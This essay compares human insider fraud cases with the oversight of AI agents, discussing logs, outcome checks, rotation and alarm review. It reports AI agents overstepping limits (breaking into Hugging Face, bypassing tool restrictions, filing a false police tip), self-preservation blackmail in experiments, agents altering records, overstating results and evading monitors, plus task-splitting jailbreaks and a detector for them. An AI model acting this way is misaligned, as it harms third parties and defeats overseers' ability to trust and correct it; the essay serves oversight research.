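Crundwell was the city's comptroller from 1983 and handled all its finances. In December 1990 she opened a bank account in the city's name that only she controlled. She stole $53.7 million through it over the next 21 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012). On September 8, 2009, for example, she moved $350,000 of city money into the account and created a false invoice for a sewer project to justify the payment. She used $225,000 of it to buy a horse.

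Crundwell had to work constantly to hide the theft. She collected the city's mail so that nobody else would see the account's statements, and she blamed the city's shortage of money on late payments from the state. When she was away, she had a relative or a colleague pick up the mail and set hers aside.

In 2011 Rita Crundwell took four weeks of paid leave and another 12 weeks unpaid. The city clerk, Kathe Swanson, filled in for her that October. Swanson normally asked the bank only for the statements Crundwell told her to request, according to Auburn University, but this time she was in a hurry and asked for everything in the city's name. One statement was for an account she had never heard of. It showed deposits of $785,000 in September alone, according to the FBI agent's affidavit (Garry (2012), in *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell*). Swanson showed the statement to the mayor,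 James Burke, who took it to the FBI. Agents arrested Crundwell the following April, and she was sentenced to nearly 20 years.

An employee's leave can expose a fraud that the thief has to keep covering up, because the person filling in sees what the thief normally intercepts. Job rotation works the same way but lasts longer. Neither would do much to expose a spy like Montes, who left nothing at the office for a replacement to find.

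But Crundwell's absence alone was not enough to expose her. Since the mid-1990s, horse shows had taken her away from the office more and more, according to Chicago magazine (2012), and the arrangement with the mail had protected her each time. She was also easy to reach by phone while travelling, and her bosses thought they were getting a bargain because she gave up pay for the extra weeks. In 2011, however, Swanson got a complete set of records directly from the bank, which Crundwell could not alter. For a compulsory-leave policy to work well, the replacement likewise has to do the whole job and use records that the absent employee hasn't selected.

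Her long absences also contradict a common belief about embezzlers. In *Lessons learned from shocking municipal fraud cases* (Adamek, 2018), the fraud investigator Christopher Marquet says that people who control an organisation's money "never take vacations". Some do avoid them, but examiners in the ACFE study reported a refusal to take leave in only about 2% of cases, so a manager who relied on that sign would miss nearly all of them.

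The same study gives some support to mandatory leave. In the 27% of cases where the organisation had a policy of job rotation or mandatory leave, the median fraud cost $65,000 and lasted eight months. Without such a policy, it cost $128,000 and lasted 12 months.

This is weak evidence that the leave policy caused the difference. Organisation size cannot explain much of the gap. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees seldom have such a policy, but median losses ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the four size groups. A more likely explanation is that organisations with a leave policy are also more careful in other ways. All 18 measures that ACFE studied were associated with lower losses, including employee support programmes, whose main purpose is not to catch fraud. Organisations with those programmes lost 36% less, though their frauds lasted just as long.

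Every organisation in the study had suffered a fraud, so the figures cannot show whether compulsory leave deters people from stealing. A company with many branches could test the policy better by introducing it at a random half of them and comparing the frauds found in the two groups.

### Invisible or ignored?

People draw two conflicting lessons from cases like these. One is that reviewers who check each step separately cannot detect the harm, because each step looks innocent. The other is that there were warnings and somebody ignored them.

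Some steps showed no sign of wrongdoing when reviewed one at a time. The signature on the SolarWinds update was valid, Jia Tan's early changes to XZ Utils were useful, and a single 25-cent charge is hardly worth disputing. Even a more diligent reviewer would have approved them. In the ACFE study, 89% of frauds involved some attempt at concealment, most often with false documents.

The best-known evidence that organisations ignore warnings is weaker than it looks. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one of 20 behavioural red flags, such as living beyond their means, having money problems or being irritable, but it did not ask how many honest employees show at least one. Suppose half do, and one employee in 100 is stealing. An employee with a red flag would then have about a 1.7% chance of being a thief, compared with 1% for employees in general. Burke had felt uneasy about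 Crundwell's growing wealth, but told the Associated Press (2012) that there "wasn't anything to hang my hat on".

The comparison with Andersen's former clients is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on hindsight about particular warnings. When people looked harder at similar companies, using the same methods, they found about three times as much fraud. So most of the fraud they found was visible to someone with a reason to look. This doesn't show that reviewing individual steps works, because a new auditor examines a company's accounts as a whole.

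In many cases nobody had made a serious check. Examiners in the ACFE study said the main weakness that allowed the fraud was missing controls in 33% of cases, a lack of management review in 18%, and someone overriding an existing control in 19%. These are the examiners' judgments after the event, but they suggest that ordinary employee fraud seldom requires a scheme that would defeat a careful reviewer.

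A competent check of a single step would have exposed Crundwell's fraud in Dixon. She made more than 179 false invoices that appeared to come from the state's transport department but lacked the emblem on genuine ones, Shaw Local (2013) reported. Anyone who had compared one with a real invoice, or asked the department about a payment, could have caught her. The bank and two accounting firms later agreed to pay $40 million to settle a lawsuit over the theft, with one of the accounting firms paying most of it, according to ABA Journal's *Bank and accountants to pay $40M settlement in city embezzlement case*.

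Reviewing individual steps is unlikely to catch a skilled intruder or a thief who takes pennies at a time, but many long-running frauds survived because checks were missing, careless or unwelcome. People who dismissed a warning deserve more blame the more easily they could have tested it. It can be reasonable to set aside a vague suspicion, but the complaints about Madoff were specific enough for the SEC to test.

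## The same pattern in AI agents: incidents and experiments

An AI agent can take part in a harmful series of innocent-looking steps for different reasons. Sometimes a person who wants the harm gives the agent the task in pieces. In other cases nobody wants the harm, but the agent breaks rules to help it finish a legitimate assignment. An agent might also pursue a harmful aim of its own against the people it works for, which would be the closest parallel to Madoff or Hanssen.

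Companies have documented real incidents of people splitting up tasks and of agents overstepping, but the evidence about agents with harmful plans of their own comes almost entirely from invented scenarios.

### People who split a harmful task

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack.

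The operators divided the attacks into small tasks that seemed innocent out of context, and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its clients' defences. Real testers make the same requests, so a reviewer who saw only one would have had little reason to refuse it. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

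Anthropic could see the requests, so it was well placed to describe them, but it published few technical details that outsiders could check. It did report Claude's failures as well as its successes. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a task helps. They gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google two harmful tasks, one involving phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and one involving an incendiary weapon. They delivered the pieces in a single prompt, one after another in the same conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared memory. They tried each combination of model, task and delivery method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. A run succeeded if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist.

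The success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the pieces were in separate sessions, which suggests that the models had recognised the purpose when they had all the pieces together. But splitting made little difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. With only two tasks, the results show that the method can work, but not how often it would work on other tasks.

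### A detector that keeps an inventory

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a list of the attack components that the AI has produced for each user. Experts first write down the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads what the AI produced, but not the user's explanation for wanting it, and marks which components appeared. Magnet adds these to the user's list and never removes any. It raises an alarm when the list contains a large enough share of the components of any one type of attack.

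Suppose an attack needs five components. A user obtains components 1 and 4 in one session, none in the second, and components 2 and 4 in the third. If 1 marks a component that is present and 0 marks one that is absent, the sessions are 10010, 00000 and 01010. Magnet combines them into 11010, with a 1 wherever any session has one. The user now has three of the five components, although they never obtained more than two in a single session.

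Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two detectors. One judges each session separately, and the other picks the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history and judges them together. Their 336 scenarios included successful attacks, failed attacks and ordinary conversations.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
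| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

The last figure follows from the combined score that Isak and Dressman report for Magnet.

Judging sessions separately missed more than half of the attacks. Most of the improvement came from looking at the user's history at all. Magnet caught only three percentage points more than the detector that used 20 messages, or about five more attacks if half of the scenarios were attacks. Magnet had a clearer advantage when Isak and Dressman flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. The share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43% for the other detector, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

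A real service would have a much smaller share of attackers than this test. If half of the scenarios were attacks, as assumed above, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. Among a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, a detector this accurate would catch 75 attackers and flag about 36,000 innocent people. Only about one alarm in 480 would be correct, so an alarm would justify reviewing an account but not closing it.

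Because Magnet never deletes a component, it may also become less reliable for heavy users of a service. Suppose an innocent web developer has a 1% chance of obtaining each of five components in any session, and any three trigger an alarm. The developer has less than a 1% chance of triggering it within ten sessions, but about a 74% chance within 100. Isak and Dressman found that adding ordinary sessions to an attacker's history did little to hide the attack, but that doesn't show how often innocent users would trigger alarms. Letting old components expire would protect the developer, but a patient attacker could then wait for earlier components to expire before obtaining more.

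Magnet detects only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. It also assumes that an attacker uses only one account, whereas the card thieves in the FTC case used over a hundred invented merchants. Isak and Dressman suggest that payment details or device information might link an attacker's accounts, but they did not test this.

### Agents that overstep to finish a task

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's system marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police.

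The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it. Agents that use websites routinely fill in forms, so to catch this submission, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the information was true, or whether the agent should be submitting anything to the police at all.

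Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four categories. Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Some cases involved US government websites. The company said the effects were minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

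OpenAI's agents did much more harm that July. While taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet. But they had access to an internal server that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet. The timeline comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

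| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes on the server; some reached the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator powers over the server | An alert led responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
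| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the unauthorised access, took the server offline and closed the gaps they knew about |
| July 7–13 | Built a new message board after tests resumed, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a security incident; OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
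| July 19–20 | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face |

The alert on July 19 concerned activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. The two companies' records matched, much as the dates of Ames's meetings matched those of his deposits.

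OpenAI had flagged and dismissed the problem on June 27. The dismissal is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, where network scanning would not look especially strange. But the responders had also seen that the agents were using a software server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI repaired the server in July, but its incident-response leaders did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Agents had a new message board the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

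This incident is better documented than most because Hugging Face had its own records and OpenAI brought in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. That week includes the break-in, but not the June 27 decision or OpenAI's response after Hugging Face's announcement.

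OpenAI says that the agents were trying to complete the test. It had trained the model behind most of the intrusion to be persistent and to work with other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. The agents' plans in the intrusion were long and elaborate, but they served an assigned goal. Agents can therefore behave much like hostile intruders while aiming only for a good score.

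### Searching the records afterwards

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic had found three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what Claude wrote and did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company discovered these in August while assembling material for METR, and found in them a fourth incident, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic had kept the record of it.

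Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but the scan would have missed misconduct that did not involve the internet. Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge Claude's actions, and a reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots may excuse its mistakes.

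Claude's instructions in these tests described the targets as part of a simulation. That makes the attacks more excusable but may not fully explain them. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic found that Claude never hid evidence or tried to coordinate with other agents, and that it sometimes tried to stop the task.

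These incident counts do not show how often an agent will overstep when it has the opportunity, but a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offers one estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute ran the exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, and that in nine runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access, instructions to hack and none of its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

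### Agents with harmful plans of their own

None of these incidents shows an agent pursuing a harmful aim that did not come from its assignment. Researchers have mostly looked for such aims in invented settings. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email could read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

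The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid the shutdown. The 96% figure therefore does not predict how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company, and Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The blackmail also took only a few steps. The experiment tested whether a model would do something harmful to protect itself, not whether it could sustain a long scheme while passing review.

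According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic reported that its models stopped blackmailing people in the same scenarios from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. But in its documentation for Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Willison quoted on his blog in October 2025, Anthropic explained that it had withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it thought it was in a test. The company therefore did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative of a real situation.

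A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. In one version of the 2025 experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it concluded that the situation was a test. Better training and better recognition of tests would both lower the blackmail rate, so researchers could not tell from the rate alone which had caused a drop.

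Later experiments are closer to the older frauds. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog describe simulations in which an agent altered records, hid a change to code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act on its behalf. In some cases the model disobeyed the user for a reason of its own, such as protecting another model. Altering a record is a more serious problem for oversight than blackmail, because nobody receives a threat and a reviewer who trusts the record will approve the result.

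### Early refusals and divided tasks

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an agent can in principle review its own work and stop at any step. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen stop when a task becomes harmful. Its 300 tasks have innocent instructions, and the danger appears only in the task's context or as the agent carries it out. For example, a user asks the agent to forward a document that contains confidential passwords.

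Most of the agents caused harm in more than 90% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73.0%. They caused harm much less often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state the harmful purpose. Ding and colleagues found that safety training took effect mainly in the first few steps and that agents rarely reassessed the task later.

These percentages overstate how often a single attempt causes harm. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, so Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate per run could have been from 24% to 73%. That model also dates from 2025, and newer ones may reassess more often.

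Claude 4.5 Sonnet's figure rose to 92.7% in a system where one model divided the task and another carried out the pieces. Claude could not work out the user's original request from the pieces, even when the researchers gave it all of them joined together. A system designed to make agents more productive can thus accidentally split a task the way an attacker does deliberately.

A reviewer is more likely to catch harm built from innocuous steps when the results end up in one place. Isak and Dressman cite an experiment called MOSAIC-Bench, in which coding agents given a series of innocuous assignments wrote software with an exploitable flaw in 53% to 86% of cases. AI reviewers that could examine the code itself rejected most of the flawed changes but approved about a quarter, which is a serious failure rate for a security check. A service whose users combine the results elsewhere has to reconstruct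 the whole from its own records.

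## Which lessons carry over to overseeing AI agents

Some security specialists now treat AI agents as a kind of insider. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by acting in potentially harmful ways, and argue that "entity" could replace "person" in the definition just as well. Martin used to head the British government's protective-security agency, and Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the risk from AI models inside government "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. They point out that official American definitions of insider risk include unwitting harm, so nobody has to show that a model intends anything. Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that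 any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even if it isn't malicious.

Others think the comparison is misleading. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, drew on interviews with professional investigators, one of whom called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". An analyst studying a new Russian hacking group can draw on decades of knowledge about what such groups want, but has no such background for an AI. *Signals in the Noise* argues that this objection is strongest for an agent loose on the internet. An organisation that deploys its own agent knows the agent's task, its access and the people it works for. WorkOS, a software company, says that the analogy "breaks on motive", and cites a Google DeepMind review of a million agent runs in which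 most incidents came from overeagerness.

Human insiders are not always malicious either. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from many fields for the managers of nuclear sites. One example is Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of a nuclear power plant to draw attention to its poor security. The comparison between human insiders and AI agents is therefore still useful despite their different motives, but the difference affects which lessons to trust. Lessons about records and permissions mostly carry over because they depend on what the culprit can access, while lessons about what the culprit wants, fears or buys are much less reliable for an AI agent.

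### Outside records and totals

A query to the central share depository would have shown that Madoff's statements were false, because he could forge paper but couldn't change the depository's balances. Overseers can sometimes check an AI agent's work in a way the agent can't tamper with either. For example, a company can compare the payments an agent reports with the bank's own statement, or run the agent's finished software on a machine the agent has never had access to.

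The company has an advantage over the SEC because it decides what the agent can alter before the work begins, whereas the SEC had to look for a record that happened to be beyond Madoff's reach. Nadella argues that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model, a principle that computer security has followed since the 1970s. The company can easily lose this advantage, for instance by letting a coding agent write both the software and its tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI developers delegate research to their own agents, mentions that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

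Adding up effects by beneficiary helps detect salami slicing because the thief has to collect the money somewhere. An AI agent may not need to collect anything. If it cuts corners to finish its assignments, the damage may be spread over many customers without enriching anyone, and a search for the beneficiary will find nothing. Adding up effects by target carries over better. The target is whatever the actions affect, such as a customer's account, a database or a supplier.

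Totals for each agent are less useful, because many agents can contribute to one result. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote. If 500 of them each weaken one setting on the same server, only the server's total looks unusual.

### Logs, small violations and conflicting answers

The FBI stored a record of Hanssen's searches but did not read it. Such a record is useful only if it is complete and somebody has time to read it. Time is less of an obstacle with AI agents, since one model can read another's transcripts, as Anthropic showed when it searched hundreds of millions of them. But the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.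 Like the FBI, Anthropic had waited for a reason to look. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

It is harder to guarantee that logs are complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled the filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where about 50,000 people rated and tested Anthropic's models. Over the same period, the setting also stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges for review. The users were people, but the same fault would hide an agent's actions. An empty list of alerts can mean that everyone behaved well or that the alerts were off, so somebody has to check regularly that each log is still receiving entries. Logs also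 need to be kept for a long time. In the BRICKSTORM intrusions, many victims had deleted the early records before they knew they needed them. Anthropic could find its fourth incident after seven months only because it still had the transcript.

Keeping records of small violations in one place might have stopped Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had been defending suicide bombers to his colleagues for years. Bunn and Sagan explain that the Army kept detailed personal files only at an officer's current base and destroyed them when the officer moved on. The evaluations that were sent to Hasan's next post were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist.

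A central file is useful because an employee who moves to another base is still the same person. Thousands of AI agents can be copies of one model, so, unlike in a department of people, a violation by one is evidence about all of them. But developers replace models every few months, and the same model can behave differently with other instructions or tools, so a useful record has to include the version and the circumstances. Martin and Mercer suggest that a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems, which currently have none.

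Madoff gave several different accounts of how many clients he had. This should have led the SEC to widen its inquiry, because a manager with nothing to hide would know the number. But a language model can contradict itself without any intent to deceive, since models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence. Contradictions are therefore weaker evidence of bad intent in an agent than in a person, and treating each one as a sign of deceit would produce many false alarms.

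An overseer learns most when an agent's account conflicts with a record the agent could not have written, and such a conflict is a good reason to establish the facts. If the agent reports that it deleted ten files and the storage system lists 400 deletions, the overseer needs to explain the other 390, whatever the agent intended. If the cause turns out to be a general fault, the overseer should look for it in every other agent with the same model and permissions.

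### How much a clean result is worth

The SEC's five reviews of Madoff proved nothing because forged documents would have passed them as easily as genuine ones. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar failure at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, where the guards took part in mock attacks. Their managers told them up to three weeks beforehand which buildings would be attacked and by how many people. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that registered hits on them. The guards' employer received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses.

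Models can often detect when researchers are testing them, so their evaluations can fail in much the same way. Pistillo and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, and that the standard evaluations did not distinguish such models from the ones the company releases. If an evaluation passes 95% of well-behaved models and 90% of deliberately misaligned ones, an overseer who thought a model had a 10% chance of being misaligned should still put that chance at about 9.5% after it passes.

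That finding is discouraging, but it also shows an advantage that AI researchers have over the SEC. They can build a bad model and measure how often a test catches it, while the SEC had no known fraudsters to test its examiners on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes too far in concluding that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agent with subtly wrong goals, because it defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. Whether a real model with wrong goals would always do so is an open question.

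The reviewers need testing as well. American airport security adds images of fake weapons to X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them, and medical laboratories must process samples whose results inspectors already know. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known errors into the actions people are asked to approve. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have tried this on the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people behind those monitors.

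Real use can provide some of the evidence that tests lack. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. Many users would notice if an agent wrecked their files, but they would be much less likely to notice if it slightly favoured a particular supplier.

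### Changing who does the work

Rita Crundwell's theft in Dixon came to light while a colleague was filling in for her. The discovery required a fraud that needed constant upkeep, a replacement who had no part in it, and a full set of bank records.

An organisation can replace an AI agent for a day much more easily than it can send an employee on leave, and it can do so at random. But if the replacement is a copy of the same model, it may make the same choices for the same reasons. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other's output. This should help, but it is uncertain how much, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

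Requiring two parties to act together is a weaker safeguard when the same tactic can sway both. Bunn and Sagan recount the 2004 theft of £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. The thieves took both managers' families hostage. Similarly, one misleading document could sway two copies of the same AI model.

An agent that takes over a task usually starts with its predecessor's notes and summary. Rotation works better if the new agent relies instead on the original assignment and outside records. Even then, rotation will not uncover harm that required no ongoing effort, such as copying a document.

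### What the overseer of an AI agent gains

An organisation can record nearly everything an agent reads, writes and does, whereas the CIA had no transcript of Ames's lunches with his Soviet courier. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text is helpful, but Nadella warns against relying on it alone, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that it reflects how the model reached its decision. Martin and Mercer add that people also give rational-sounding explanations that may not match their real reasons.

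Agents are also far easier to test than employees. An overseer can put the same situation to thousands of identical copies, none with any memory of the others' tests. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance of catching it. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would probably escape those tests, and an agent that does 100,000 jobs a day would then commit it about ten times a day. These estimates hold only if the model behaves the same way in tests as at work.

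Researchers can also look inside a model. Martin and Mercer describe mathematical probes that locate where a model represents particular information. The CIA's closest equivalent was the polygraph, which Ames passed twice. But developers still cannot trace most of a model's behaviour to specific causes, so such inspections work better as an additional warning sign than as proof that the model has done nothing wrong.

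### What the overseer loses

Investigators closed in on Ames through his house and his bank deposits. An AI agent doesn't buy a house, get divorced, run up debts or have a career that can go wrong. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92% of the attacks followed an unpleasant event at work, such as a dismissal or a demotion, and 97% of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or colleague. Like ACFE's figures on red flags, these figures leave out innocent employees, but such signs at least gave investigators a starting point. Martin and Mercer note that nobody knows what the early warning signs look like in an AI.

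Occupational frauds are most often discovered through tips, usually from people who work near the culprit. Few people are similarly placed to notice what an AI agent does. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic staff read less than 0.01% of what the company's internal agents do. Other agents see more, and an organisation could ask them to report what they notice, but there is no record yet of how reliably they would do so.

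Overseers of AI agents also lose punishment as a deterrent. Hanssen said he would not have spied if he had thought detection very likely, but it is unclear what punishing a model would involve. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, argues that penalties could still influence AI agents, because an agent that pursues goals might avoid whatever frustrates them, even if it feels no fear. That is plausible for an agent that has lasting aims and can foresee being caught. It is harder to apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face to do well in a test, because a penalty after the test might not have mattered to them.

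Developers can retrain a model that has misbehaved, which gives them more direct influence over it than any employer has over an employee. But the model may learn to evade the monitor while continuing to misbehave. Anthropic says it modified a new monitor for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion.

Human schemes also tend to be slow. Madoff's lasted decades, giving others many chances to expose it. In one incident OpenAI reported, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time.

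Finally, an AI reviewer may not be independent of the agent it reviews. If both are copies of one model, the review may add little, as when the SEC repeatedly checked Madoff's own documents. Nadella warns against treating such systems as "nested black boxes", in which one model that nobody fully understands monitors another.

### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If a person needs 15 minutes to review each of these 1,000 false alarms, the company needs 250 hours of review every day, or about 31 people working eight hours each.

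The 0.1% figure is realistic. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts on its most-used internal platform, or about 100,000 a week. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 25,000 hours. People read about 50 of them, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest.

Staff who face too many false alarms stop responding. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and began hammering on a building that held enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They had set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Guards inside the building mistook the hammering for construction work, although it was not yet dawn.

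The company can save time by grouping the alarms by task and target. Many of the 1,000 will have the same cause, such as a nightly job that looks destructive each time it deletes temporary files. If the alarms fall into 120 groups and each group takes half an hour to review, the whole review takes 60 hours.

Checking outcomes reduces human review further. Suppose the million actions make up 20,000 tasks, and the company automatically compares the result of each task with an outside record, such as a bank statement or an independent backup. If the comparison wrongly fails for 0.2% of tasks, people have 40 discrepancies to investigate. They would still review flagged actions that nobody could undo, say 50 of the 1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a similar division, with automatic rules for reversible, low-risk actions and human review for irreversible ones.

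| Method | What people review each day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm separately | 1,000 alarms, 15 minutes each | 250 |
| Alarms grouped by task and target | 120 groups, 30 minutes each | 60 |
| Outcome checks, plus irreversible actions | 40 discrepancies at 30 minutes and 50 actions at 15 minutes | 32.5 |

Outcome checks can also reveal harm that triggered no alarm. If agents overpay one supplier by $2 on each of 5,000 invoices, no single payment looks odd, but the supplier's total is $10,000 too high.

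Each of these savings makes some harm harder to detect. If one alarm in a group of 300 is harmful, a reviewer who checks three at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. Totals by supplier won't show much if the overpayments are spread across thousands of suppliers. An outcome check covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to measure, so a check that files are still there and balances are correct would miss an agent copying a confidential file.

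A single incident could also produce far more alarms than these averages suggest. Pistillo and colleagues consider one that produces 5,000 alarms at a company whose staff can review 50 a week. Clearing the backlog at that rate would take almost two years, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would work faster in an emergency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a limit on each reviewer's workload in advance, and slowing or pausing the less important agents whenever the queue exceeds it. Few employers could send most of their staff home whenever the auditors fell behind, but pausing agents only delays their work.

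### An agent that plans around the checks

The people in the earlier cases were often careless, as Hanssen was with his bank deposits and Crundwell with her false invoices. A much more capable agent might not make these mistakes. If it knew which totals the company checked and how long the company kept its logs, it could plan accordingly. Martin and Mercer point out that its training data might include every known insider case. The precedents may therefore make these checks look more effective than they would be against such an agent.

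Ordinary people can already defeat trusted security checks. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of tamper-evident seal, which are meant to show whether anyone has opened a container. Using materials from a hardware shop, the researchers defeated all 120 in about five minutes on average, and the usual inspections did not detect the tampering. It would be rash to assume that a monitor looking for suspicious behaviour would work better against a capable AI agent.

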